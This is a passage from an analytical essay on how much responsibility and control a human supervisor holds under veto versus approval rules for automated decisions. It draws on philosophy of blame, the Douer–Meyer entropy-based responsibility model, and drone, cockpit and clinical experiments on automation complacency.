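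The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating states and normally decides by consensus, which it defines as the absence of any objection. The *Rules of Procedure of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe* (2006) add a safeguard before a silence procedure can begin. In the OSCE's regular councils, the chair must propose the procedure at a meeting, and any state present can block its use. For decisions by foreign ministers between their meetings, the ambassadors in Vienna must first recommend the procedure, after the states have reached or approached consensus on the text. The ministers then have at least five days to object.

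| Case | Who agreed that silence would count | Time to object | Effect of an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The uncle's letter | The uncle alone | He set no deadline for a refusal | No sale |
| UN General Assembly, 2020 | The member states | At least 72 hours | The draft fails, and talks may resume |
| OSCE foreign ministers | The participating states, again for each decision | At least five days | The decision fails |
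| Hospital veto window | The managers who adopted the rule | 30 seconds | The server stays connected, and so does any real attacker |

The diplomats' silence is legitimate partly because they have extra time, but also because the states bound by the rule agreed to it and employ staff to read the drafts. Each state also speaks only for itself, and negotiations can continue if it objects. The analyst, by contrast, had no part in choosing her rule. She decides on behalf of patients she has never met, and if she objects wrongly, an attack may spread through the hospital.

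The UN General Assembly (2020) announced on 27 March that the procedure had itself passed by silence, three days after the president circulated a draft. States had not yet agreed that silence would count as approval, so that round somewhat resembled the uncle's letter. But the Assembly had long adopted many resolutions without a vote when nobody objected, so delegations understood what silence would mean. They also extended the procedure in May, after seeing it work.

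A hospital could adopt some of these safeguards without waiting 72 hours. It could consult analysts before setting the window, and let them require an approval rule for the servers that worry them most. It could also let them record that they had no time to form an opinion, much as a state can explain its position after a draft has passed.

### Omissions that made no difference

An analyst who has not approved a disconnection may still deserve blame for failing to stop it. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who explain moral responsibility in terms of control, described a man who sees a child drowning near a beach. He believes he could easily save her, but he can't be bothered and walks on. He doesn't know that sharks in the water would have killed him before he reached her. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that he is to blame for not trying to save the child, but not for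 her death. He controlled whether he dived in but not whether she lived, because nothing he could have done would have saved her.

Suppose that the analyst was watching football on her phone when the notice appeared, and that the stop command takes forty seconds to reach the server, which she didn't know. Like the man on the beach, she neglected to do something she thought she could do. The hospital can blame her for not watching, and may discipline her for it, but it can't fairly blame her for the disconnection or the harm to the patient, because even the most attentive analyst would have pressed the button and still lost the server.

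The analyst's job affects only part of this verdict. She had a specific duty to watch, while the man on the beach had an ordinary duty to help a stranger. If he had been the lifeguard, his neglect would have been worse, but the sharks would still have prevented the rescue.

The sharks he knew nothing about don't make the man a better person than someone who ignores a child drowning in safe water. We can criticize both men equally harshly and still hold that only the second has a death to answer for. The analyst's blame share likewise concerns blame for the outcome. A hospital that disciplines her for watching football doesn't change that share, but one that names her inattention as the cause of the patient's harm increases it. Investigators can easily make this mistake, because her inattention is obvious, while the slow command may be discovered only if someone tests it.

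An approval rule differs from a veto rule when the supervisor's decision can't change the outcome. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an action she could not have avoided, provided that whatever would have forced her played no part in what she did. Suppose that the program would have disconnected the server even if the analyst had refused, and that she, unaware of this, carelessly clicks yes. Following Frankfurt, we may well hold her responsible for the disconnection, because her click caused it. If she instead had a veto that didn't work, her silence would cause nothing, so it couldn't make her responsible for the disconnection.

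Most veto windows fall somewhere between those in which the supervisor could certainly have prevented the harm and those in which she could not have. Suppose an attentive analyst could recognise one false alarm in five within thirty seconds. By not looking, she gave up a one-in-five chance of protecting the patient. To find out whether she is also to blame for the harm, someone would have to go back to the notice and work out whether she could have recognised this particular alarm as false.

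The result also depends on which period the investigators examine. The analyst might have been too late if she had started paying attention when the notice appeared, but she might have recognised the false alarm at once if she had read the backup schedule at the start of her shift, as her duties required. An investigator who looked only at the last thirty seconds could excuse a supervisor who had been negligent for hours.

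### Accepting the role

Philosophers call this search for an earlier fault *tracing*, and their usual example is a drunk driver. He may be physically unable to brake in time when a child steps into the road, but we still blame him for the child's death because he freely got drunk knowing he would drive. Devitt (2022), who writes about soldiers working with AI, makes a similar exception to the knowledge condition. In her account, poor information excuses people from blame unless their own actions kept them from getting better information.

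The most persuasive argument for holding a supervisor responsible traces her responsibility back to her decision to take the job. The analyst knew about the thirty-second window when she took the post. She accepted the salary, and her colleagues relied on her to watch the program, perhaps dropping other precautions as a result. If she thought the window was too short, she should have objected or declined the post. Her inability to stop this particular disconnection then matters little, because she knowingly took a job in which that could happen.

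Professional life often works this way. A surgeon who agrees to operate after a night without sleep can't later use tiredness as an excuse, and a pilot in command accepts responsibility for the whole flight. Miller (2025), a philosopher who defends some autonomous weapons, holds that people who accept an institutional role take on moral as well as institutional obligations, provided that the institution and its roles have an adequate moral basis. A post that exists mainly so that somebody can take the blame would lack that basis.

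But the drunk driver knew what alcohol does to driving, so he could foresee the danger much better than most supervisors can. The analyst knew the length of the countdown when she signed her contract, but probably not how often the detector gave false alarms, or that the notice would leave out the traffic. People learn these facts on the job, and a software update can change them overnight. Her acceptance of the job can make her blameworthy only for dangers she could reasonably have foreseen when she signed.

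Refusing also makes less difference in her case. The child lives if the driver takes a taxi, but if the analyst declines the post, the hospital hires someone else with the same thirty seconds, and the patient suffers the same harm. Her choice to take the job is then like the man's choice on the beach, since the outcome is the same either way. She still accepted a duty to watch carefully, and she is to blame if she neglects it. One could reply that the hospital would have to change the thirty-second window if every analyst refused. That may be true of pilots and surgeons, who are hard to replace and have strong professional bodies, but it is much less true of a contractor whom an agency can replace within days.

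Whether staying silent counts as approval also depends on how free the worker was to object. Simmons's conditions apply to accepting a role as well as to accepting a new meeting time, and he says that silence is not consent if a person can object only by resigning and forfeiting company benefits. Many supervisors face that choice because they took their jobs before the automation was introduced. A nurse whose ward introduces diagnostic software may be able to refuse to supervise it only by leaving. Claiming that she accepted the system by staying is rather like Locke's claim that people accept a government by using its roads.

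Devitt calls people in such positions "cooked apples". Armies often explain the killing of civilians by pointing to bad apples, who intended it, or mad apples, who had lost the ability to judge. Devitt adds a third group, good soldiers whom the institution has put in situations where they can't decide well, for example because layers of software push them towards an algorithm's assessment. She expects these operators to become crumple zones. She treats both individuals and military organisations as morally responsible, though she acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether an organisation can be. She also proposes that armies assess these pressures on operators as a workplace health and safety risk.

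In return for a higher salary, the analyst could agree to pay for damage, as insurers do, but she could not take on moral blame this way. Moral blame depends on having acted badly, and a contract cannot change whether she was careful on a given night.

Tracing works better when it leads to something the supervisor could have changed after she started. By her second month, the analyst knows that the notice leaves out the traffic. If she has a safe way to report this and never uses it, she bears some of the blame for the next failure. If she reports it and her manager does nothing, most of that blame belongs to the manager. If the last person who complained lost shifts over it, her failure to report is a poor reason to blame her.

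### Control exercised beforehand

The manager in that example had control long before the countdown started. Wood (2026) uses this kind of control to defend autonomous weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch. Critics say these weapons lack "meaningful human control". Wood replies that if this phrase required a person to supervise every attack, it would rule out existing missile defences that have to act faster than people can, and would cast doubt on ordinary long-range artillery. He argues that people can control a weapon by restricting in advance what it can do.

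Wood gives the example of a weapon that identifies tanks by radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. The soldiers who deploy it can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines. They can program it to switch itself off after an hour, require several sensors to agree before it fires, and load a list of markings it must not attack. Each restriction removes some of the ways it could go wrong. Wood calls the weapon a "will-extending" system if the soldiers understand it well enough to foresee what it will do, because it then carries out what they intend. He borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. Wood thinks people need to be only in the policy loop.

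Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, whom Wood criticises, have a stricter theory of control. They require the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and they doubt that autonomous weapons can. Wood objects with the example of a thermostat. If he sets his office to a temperature that makes a sick colleague worse, the thermostat cannot respond to the moral reason to raise it. Wood argues that he still controls the temperature and is at fault for forgetting about his colleague.

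The hospital's managers could similarly restrict the program by exempting the laboratory server from automatic disconnection, suspending the program during the nightly backup, or requiring two detectors to agree. Exempting the server would have protected the patient's results from the false alarm without depending on anyone's reactions.

If Wood is right, the analyst with the veto has only a small role. She may catch a problem that nobody foresaw, such as a backup that runs on the wrong night. But she will seldom have anything to stop if managers have set the limits well, and thirty seconds will seldom be enough to make up for badly set limits. The managers are responsible for the limits unless she helped to set them.

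Wood thinks that a person who has the final decision on targets recommended by software can have less control than one who launches a weapon and can't recall it. In his view, people who habitually defer to the recommendations become "cogs in a machine", and he calls the software "will-offloading". His concern applies equally to an analyst who lets every countdown run because the program is usually right. Experiments are needed to find out how often supervisors defer in this way.

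Wood's argument is more useful for identifying who should answer for a system than for showing how much control they had. He holds that someone who fires a weapon blindly into the air has meaningful control over it and uses it with gross negligence. Control here means control over a tool, and Wood accepts that nobody fully controls outcomes. The control share concerns control over outcomes, so it could be small even for the person who deployed the system. Wood also assumes that people deploy systems competently and in good faith, and he excludes machines that learn during use, the kind that worried Matthias. A hospital manager who bought the detector from a vendor and can't explain how it classifies traffic might not meet Wood's standard of competence. In that case, neither the manager nor the analyst was in full control, and the vendor may not have known how the hospital would use the product.

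### Collective responsibility and the override

Miller's theory is designed for outcomes that several people produce together. In one of his examples, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew films the man at close range, the crew's analysts confirm the suspicion, the commander gives the order and the operator fires. Each does a different job toward a shared aim that none could achieve alone. Miller holds each person individually responsible for his or her own contribution and jointly responsible, with the others, for the killing. The group therefore can't claim that no one is responsible for the death or leave all the responsibility to the operator.

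Miller would prohibit lethal weapons that nobody can override. He prefers weapons that require human approval where they would work. He accepts on-the-loop weapons in some wartime conditions, and he describes three situations that differ in how valuable the override is.

| Situation | What the person with the override can do | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| There is enough time and information to assess each target | Make an informed and reasonably reliable judgment about every attack | The person with the override, jointly with the commanders |
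| Many attackers come at once, such as a squadron of aircraft attacking a warship with no civilians nearby | Stop the whole response before or during the battle, but not assess each target | The person with the override, for stopping or not stopping the response contrary to the rules; the commanders, for deploying the weapon |
| A single attacker is too fast to assess, such as a suicide pilot with a bomb meant for a city | Physically stop the weapon, but not on the basis of an informed judgment | The commanders who deployed the weapon |

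This gives a more precise answer about the hospital analyst than Wood does. If she can open the traffic and understand it within thirty seconds, she shares responsibility for each disconnection. If dozens of notices arrive together, she can't judge them separately, but she may notice that something is wrong with the program and switch it off for the night. She is then responsible for that larger decision. If she can do neither, she can still physically press the button but has no practical way of knowing when she should. By Miller's reasoning, the managers who adopted the rule would then be responsible for the outcome.

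The case of the single fast attacker is hard to reconcile with Miller's ban on weapons that nobody can override. The human can't make an informed decision in time, so the weapon would perform much the same without the override. Yet Miller would prohibit the weapon without an override and might permit it with one. He could reply that the operator can still shut down a weapon that is clearly malfunctioning, even if she can't assess its choice of target. That is a benefit, but it makes the override an emergency stop, and an organisation should not present it as human judgment about the attack.

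A silent supervisor also may not be taking part in a joint action. Miller's definition requires each person to act, or refrain from acting, intentionally and in the belief that this will help to achieve the shared aim. An analyst who lets the countdown run because she agrees with the program fits that definition, but one who is on the telephone doesn't, because she didn't refrain intentionally. She can't be acting jointly with the program either, since Miller argues that machines can't perform joint actions. Her partners are the managers and developers, and she contributed her agreement to keep watch. Her responsibility then depends on how freely she accepted the role and how much she knew about it.

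Joint responsibility also does not settle how much blame each person should get. Miller suggests that, other things being equal, commanders should be punished more heavily than their subordinates. But he would also allow criminal liability for the institution or unit as a whole, and this could include people who only failed to prevent or report what others did. If a hospital applied this approach carelessly, the analyst could again receive much of the blame.

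Miller thinks organisations can close responsibility gaps by redesigning roles so that someone has a clear duty and has to answer for failing in it. If the hospital wrote into the analyst's contract that she answers for every false disconnection, she would be institutionally responsible for all of them as soon as she signed. But she would be morally responsible only for those she had a fair chance to understand and stop. The people to question about the rest are the managers who chose the thirty-second limit.

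## Measuring how much control a veto gives

The analyst's chance of stopping a wrong disconnection depends on how often she looks at the notice in time and how often she recognises a false alarm when she does. If we know both rates, we can estimate how much her veto changes the outcome and how much the hospital had already determined by choosing what happens if she does nothing.

### A thousand countdowns

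Suppose, for illustration, that the program proposes 1,000 disconnections in a year and 10 of them are wrong. The analyst looks at half of the notices before the thirty seconds run out, and she is as likely to miss a wrong one as a correct one. She recognises the error in 60% of the wrong ones she looks at, and she never objects to a correct one. Suppose also that she would look at the same notices and judge them the same way under an approval rule.

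| Proposed disconnections | Number | Veto rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and she recognises the error | 3 | She stops them | She stops them |
| Wrong, and she looks but misjudges them | 2 | They go through | They go through |
| Wrong, and she never sees them | 5 | They go through | They wait |
| Correct, and she looks at them | 495 | They go through | They go through |
| Correct, and she never sees them | 495 | They go through | They wait |

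Under the veto rule, 7 wrong disconnections go through. Under the approval rule only 2 do, but 495 correct ones wait for an answer while any real attacker stays on the network. The analyst's judgement stops 3 errors in both cases. The difference of 5 errors comes from the default, which would have determined the same outcome in those cases with no analyst present.

The approval rule therefore delays 99 correct disconnections for every wrong one it prevents. The rule is worth having only if a wrong disconnection does more than 99 times as much harm as a delayed correct one. That ratio is the number of correct proposals for each wrong one, so it doesn't depend on how attentive or skilled the analyst is. She affects how often the default applies, but which default is better depends on the program's error rate and the harm each kind of mistake does, both of which the managers could estimate before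 hiring anyone.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call an approval requirement a "gate" and a veto window a "switch". They argue that the human's causal role changes in kind between the two, and that this is obscured on the ten-level automation scale, where the step from level 5 to level 6 is just another increment. In their account, a supervisor who watches and doesn't intervene makes no causal difference to that output, but under the legal test described earlier, the analyst's silence counted as a cause. Baum and Laux still value watchful silence, since the supervisor would have stopped a bad output. But the analyst was watching only half the time, and even then would have stopped only 60% of the errors.

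### Seven identical log entries

If the hospital later investigates the 7 wrong disconnections under the veto rule, it will find the same log entry for each: notice sent, thirty seconds elapsed, no objection, server disconnected. The 990 correct disconnections have that entry too. The log doesn't show which 5 notices she never saw and which 2 she misjudged. Anyone who treats each silence as a decision will blame her for 7 bad decisions when she made 2.

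The approval rule produces better evidence because its log would contain a yes for each of the 2 errors she let through and no answer for the 5 she missed.

### Changing her attention and skill

The number of errors she stops is the number of wrong proposals multiplied by her rates of attention and recognition. The fractions below are averages over many such years.

| Looks in time | Recognises an error | Errors she stops | Errors that go through, veto | Errors that go through, approval | Correct ones that wait, approval |
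|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 3 | 7 | 2 | 495 |
| 50% | 90% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 495 |
| 90% | 60% | 5.4 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 99 |
| 90% | 20% | 1.8 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 99 |
| 100% | 60% | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Because the two rates multiply, each limits how much improving the other can help. Even an analyst who recognised every error would stop only 5 if she looked half the time. Under the approval rule, raising attention from 50% to 90% lets more errors through, because the analyst approves some false alarms that would otherwise have waited. However, 396 fewer correct disconnections wait.

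The row with 90% attention and 20% recognition is the worst for the analyst. It could describe someone who rarely leaves her desk but whose notices don't include the traffic. She stops fewer than 2 errors in 10, but footage from a camera over her desk would show that she looked at most of the ones that went through, so she would appear to have had every chance to stop them.

A fixed rate of attention is a simplification. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and compares a safeguard that refers five actions a day to a human with one that refers five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine request, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents.

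Fatigue could undo the advantage of the approval rule. If the analyst gets into the habit of clicking yes on notices she hasn't read, the 5 unseen errors go through along with the 2 she misjudged, and correct disconnections happen without delay. The results are the same as under a veto rule, but the hospital's log now shows that she explicitly approved all 7 errors.

### The responsibility quantification model

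In the example, the analyst stops 3 errors out of 10, so 30% is a reasonable first estimate of her control share. Calculating it requires knowing which proposals were wrong. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposed a measure that doesn't need this information. It estimates how much of the variation in what happens comes from the human and how much from the machine.

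The measure uses *entropy*, which measures how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. An event that happens 3 times in 1,000 has an entropy of about 0.03 bits, because someone who always predicts that it won't happen will almost always be right. Entropy is the sum of each possible result's probability multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign of the total reversed.

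Douer and Meyer define the human's share of causal responsibility as

**Share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)**

Here *Z* is the outcome and *Y* is everything the automation contributed, including its readings, its analysis and the action it selected. *H(Z)* is the uncertainty about the outcome, and *H(Z | Y)* is the average uncertainty left once we know *Y*. The human is the only other source of variation in the model, so the remaining uncertainty is attributed to the human. The human's share is 0 if knowing *Y* is always enough to predict the outcome, and 1 if it doesn't help at all.

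To apply this to the hospital, we need some traffic that the program left alone. If we counted only the 1,000 proposals, the program would have made a proposal every time, so knowing what it did would remove no uncertainty, and the analyst would get a 100% share for three vetoes. So suppose there were also 1,000 bursts of traffic that neither the program nor the analyst acted on.

| | Veto rule | Approval rule |
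|---|---|---|
| Events that end in disconnection, out of 2,000 | 997 | 497 |
| Uncertainty about the outcome, H(Z) | 1.00 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Uncertainty left when the program proposed nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty left when the program proposed a disconnection | 0.029 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Average uncertainty left, H(Z \| Y) | 0.015 bits | 0.50 bits |
| The analyst's share | 1.5% | 62% |

Under the veto rule, a proposal almost always leads to a disconnection, so the outcome varies little and the analyst can account for little of that variation. Under the approval rule, a proposal leads to a disconnection only about half the time. The analyst sees the same notices and makes the same judgements in both columns, but her share is about forty times larger under the approval rule because her absences now change the outcome. The model counts this effect as influence, even when she is absent only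 because she is on the telephone.

Douer and Meyer found that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same share. Their model ignores time, so the human always makes a decision, and the two cases differ only in whether the human carries it out by acting or by staying silent. The hospital example is consistent with this finding if the analyst looks at every notice, because her share is then 2.6% under either rule.

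### Why a better machine leaves the human a smaller share

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or harmless "noise". A human with a separate source of information then decides whether to attack. They describe the weapon and the human each by a *detection sensitivity*, the distance between the average readings for targets and for noise, measured in standard deviations. The human knows how good the machine is and rationally combines its classification with their own information.

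If the machine is much more sensitive than the human, a rational human will usually follow it. Anyone who knows the machine's classification can then predict the human's decision, so little uncertainty is left and the human's share is small. Douer and Meyer proved that the share rises with the human's sensitivity and falls with the machine's. In their numerical example, where one object in five is a target, the human's share is below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to what the human can already see.

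The human in this calculation can always overrule the machine. The human's share is small because deferring is sensible, so a small share doesn't show that the power to override isn't real. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applied the model to a control room and put the operator's share at zero, because following the alert system was always the best choice. Her employer could still truthfully tell her that the final decision was hers. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", and that such a person may be there only to satisfy regulators.

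The share can also grow when the human and the designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. If they agree, and the machine is three times as sensitive as the human, the share is under 10%. It rises to 40–50% if the human's threshold for acting is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. An analyst who worries about lost laboratory results far more than the program's designers did would overrule it more often, so her share would rise even though she was no better at spotting attacks.

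*Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) relaxes some of the assumptions, with a version for decisions in which conditions change over time. Saad and Meyer found that the human's responsibility can be very sensitive to a loss of detection ability, for example through fatigue, and they call this effect a "Responsibility Cliff". The hospital's estimate for an analyst at the start of a night shift could therefore be badly wrong by the end.

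The original model would treat supervising automated decisions and receiving automated advice alike if the human had the same information and the final word in both. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared that model with people's behaviour. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer, 2025) adapted it to reflect how an organisation presents the automation's role. In the 2025 paper's experiment with 400 participants, people tended to contribute less when they supervised automated decisions than when the automation advised them.

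### Influence is not merit

The model doesn't account for whether an intervention was right or how much was at stake. The analyst's share would still be 1.5% if she had vetoed three correct disconnections and missed all 10 errors, or if each of her vetoes had saved a patient's life.

This is a serious weakness for judging supervisors, who are often there mainly to make rare but correct interventions. Suppose the program made only one error in 1,000 proposals and the analyst always caught it. She would prevent every wrong disconnection, but her share of control under the model would be about 0.6%. For a veto, the fraction of errors she can stop is a better measure of her power to prevent harm, although calculating it requires knowing which proposals were errors.

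The share may overstate even the human's influence. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) explains that the information left once one source is known consists of what only the other source provides and what is available only from both together. In the hospital example, part of the analyst's 62% therefore comes from her and the program together, because her yes disconnects a server only when the program has proposed it.

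The share is also an average over many events, so an investigator can't use it to determine how responsible someone was for one accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the human's own observation. The other rates how reasonable the decision was, given what the human knew.

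In their example, an alert system reports a signal, and the human overrules it. The alert alone would make a signal 72% likely, while the human's own observation alone would make it 1% likely. Combining the two correctly gives a probability of 8%. By their measure, the human supplied 79% of the information, although the system was the more sensitive detector. There was a signal, so the decision turned out badly. But it still gets the highest possible rating for reasonableness, because rejecting the alert had an expected value of 7.6 and accepting it had an expected value of −8.4.

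The rating works well for clear cases like this one, but it depends on the units of the payoffs. Accepting the alert gets a rating of almost zero. Dividing all the payoffs by ten would leave the choice unchanged but raise that rating to about 0.2. Investigators could still use the rating to identify the better option, but its exact value means little.

Douer and Meyer set the human's contribution at zero where a system determined the action by itself, as when a car brakes without the driver. By that reasoning, the analyst contributed nothing to the 5 wrong disconnections she never saw. In the other 2, it was reasonable for her to let the countdown run if the traffic on her screen looked like an attack.

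Another formal approach gives the analyst a much larger number. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure responsibility by how close a person came to making the difference. The degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's choice would decide the result. Each person who votes for the winner gets 1 in a 6–5 election and 1/6 in an 11–0 election. An analyst with a working button gets 1 for each of the 7 errors, since pressing it would have prevented the error. The manager who chose the veto rule also gets 1 for each of the 5 that the analyst never saw, because an approval rule would have prevented them. These numbers are not shares of a fixed total, so a high number for the analyst does not lower the manager's.

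Chockler and Halpern calculate blame separately, by averaging a person's degree of responsibility over the situations she thought possible. If the analyst knew only that one proposal in a hundred was wrong, her degree of blame for letting one run would be about 0.01. But it would be the same if she had deliberately avoided looking. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) instead takes account of what each agent could be expected to know, which would count against an analyst who chose not to look.

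Douer and Meyer's formula divides influence between the human and the automation, but it doesn't divide the automation's share among the developers and managers who built the detector, bought it and set the countdown. In the hospital example, the managers could raise the analyst's share from 1.5% to 62% by changing the default, and the formula would give them no share under either rule.

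## Experiments on people who hold a veto

The hospital example assumed that the analyst looks at half the notices and recognises 60% of the false alarms she sees. Researchers have measured how real people do in similar jobs by putting students, pilots, air traffic controllers and physicians in charge of automated systems and confronting them with errors or emergencies. Most of this work dates from the late 1990s and early 2000s and concerns aircraft. The machines have changed enormously since then, but the studies measure human attention and judgement. Two experiments from 2026 give some idea of whether the older results still hold.

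### Thirty seconds to stop a drone

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested a veto window as long as the hospital's. Sheridan had co-written the ten-level scale of automation 27 years earlier. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. Nine were air force officers or reserve officer trainees, and all twelve had at least 90 minutes of training on the software.

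Each person used one of four versions. In the manual version (level 1), the operator worked from tables of text and gave every order. The timeline version (level 2) showed the same information in a chart. The advice version (level 4) also marked upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them. In the veto version (level 6), the drones armed and fired by themselves. Before each action, a countdown box appeared for up to 30 seconds, and the operator could cancel the action.

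Each participant flew two half-hour missions, one with 7 changes of plan and one with 13. The plan changed when, for example, a new threat appeared or a drone had to return to base.

| Measure | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mission score | Veto | Advice |
| Total time that drones waited for attention | Veto | Advice |
| Awareness of the situation | Veto | Advice |
| Spare attention | Timeline | Manual |
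| Targets destroyed in error | Timeline and advice | Manual and veto |

The veto helped because it relieved people of routine firing and left them more time to watch the map. On the busier mission, people with the veto clearly outscored those with the advice version, who spent too long rearranging their schedules far into the future. The veto group did not reliably outscore the other two groups.

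The last row shows a possible drawback. Operators sometimes received an urgent message, with an alert sound, that a target was now off limits. They then had to make sure that no drone fired on it. They failed eight times in the whole experiment, including seven times on the busier mission. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the people with a veto had become complacent and let the computer fire without watching it closely enough.

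The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Each version had only three users, and eight errors are too few to compare four versions. The statistical test gave a p-value of 0.878, which means chance alone would usually produce differences at least that large. The people who fired by hand also made the most errors, so the veto can't be the only explanation. But the mission score included a heavy penalty for wrong targets, and the veto version still scored highest. Whether it was the best version depends on the size of that penalty, and Mitchell and colleagues thought that bombing the wrong target is probably far worse than missing the right one.

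The veto users could also stop a drone by deleting the target from its plan. They correctly called off 13 actions, only 5 of them with the countdown box. Deleting the target took more steps, and Mitchell and colleagues saw it as a sign that these operators understood the situation well. Deleting a target also resembles the advance limits that Wood recommends for weapons.

The experiment doesn't compare a veto with an approval rule because Mitchell and colleagues left out level 5, which they thought too similar to its neighbours. Baum and Laux, however, regard the step from 5 to 6 as a change in kind. Mitchell and colleagues do cite an earlier study by Ruff and colleagues of people supervising several drones, in which an approval rule outperformed both manual control and a veto.

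### Complacency in people who know the machine makes mistakes

Automation complacency is a decline in how closely a person monitors a system that usually works. In *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA, Skitka measured it with many more people and a clean comparison.

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to press the right button. Half of the students had an automated aid that was meant to announce each event and tell them what to do. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another 6. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

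Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events that the aid failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions, even though the same screen showed a correct gauge or map. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. In terms of the hospital example, these supervisors caught about 59% of the aid's omissions and about 35% of its wrong instructions.

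The students overestimated how often the aid made mistakes. On average they guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. This is discouraging for employers who hope to prevent complacency by warning staff that the software makes mistakes, since these students had heard that warning and believed it.

The aid was still worth installing, since students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't. But many of the remaining errors would look like the supervisor's fault, because the gauge was in the red and she didn't react. An aid like this one regularly leaves people with the kind of partial information that exposed the operators in Elish's cases to blame.

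Students earning course credit may take less care than professionals. The drone operators had more at stake, including a $50 prize, but their attention also lapsed. Between 63% and 72% of the drones' waiting time occurred because operators didn't realise that a drone needed them. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that one person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, however well the vehicles fly themselves.

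Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes recent research on AI assistants with similar results. Participants relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and when such a system later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

### Giving consent without seeing the problem

An approval rule should protect against lapses of attention. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well it protects against errors that the person has a chance to look at. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents in a study where air traffic controllers sent instructions and the cockpit automation proposed how to carry them out, but could proceed only with the pilots' consent.

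Each descent contained a conflict, either because the controller's instruction had incompatible goals or because the automation carried out the instruction inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation carried out an instruction inappropriately, and they were most likely to miss this when it did more than they expected.

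*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how some flight computers delete all the altitude limits stored for the descent when a pilot enters a new runway. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to respect those limits. Pilots of automated aircraft tend to check the displays that should confirm what they expect, so they don't look for a deletion they have no reason to expect.

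People may also miss an error when they look in the right place. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study in which some pilots had a system that automatically loaded controllers' instructions into the autopilot. Those pilots knew less about the state of their aircraft and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. When the aircraft then climbed, they were slow to respond or did the wrong thing, such as troubleshooting an autopilot they presumed was faulty.

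These results show a limit of approval rules. In the hospital example, the rule held back the errors that the analyst never saw but not those she misjudged. The pilots were at the controls and responding, so their errors were misjudgements. Giving them a veto instead would probably have made little difference to those errors, although Olson and Sarter did not test this.

Physicians working with AI in 2026 had much the same difficulty. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised trial that npj Digital Medicine published on 13 November. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

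At the start of that range, the physicians would have scored about 90% by always agreeing with the AI, so their own judgement lowered their accuracy. At the end, the AI was wrong every time, so they could only be correct by overruling it. They did so in more than half of the cases, which is much better than blind obedience but far from reliable protection. They also had an easier job than someone with a veto, because they had to give their own answer each time and couldn't just let a countdown run.

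The researchers also tried a common remedy, requiring one group to form its own opinion before seeing the AI's. In the final stage that group scored 52%, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 people in the trial, chance may explain some of the gap, but there is no sign that the remedy worked. Neely points out that 38% of the participants were still in training and that real systems seldom fail so abruptly. But an abrupt failure should be easier to notice than a gradual one, which makes the low detection rates more striking.

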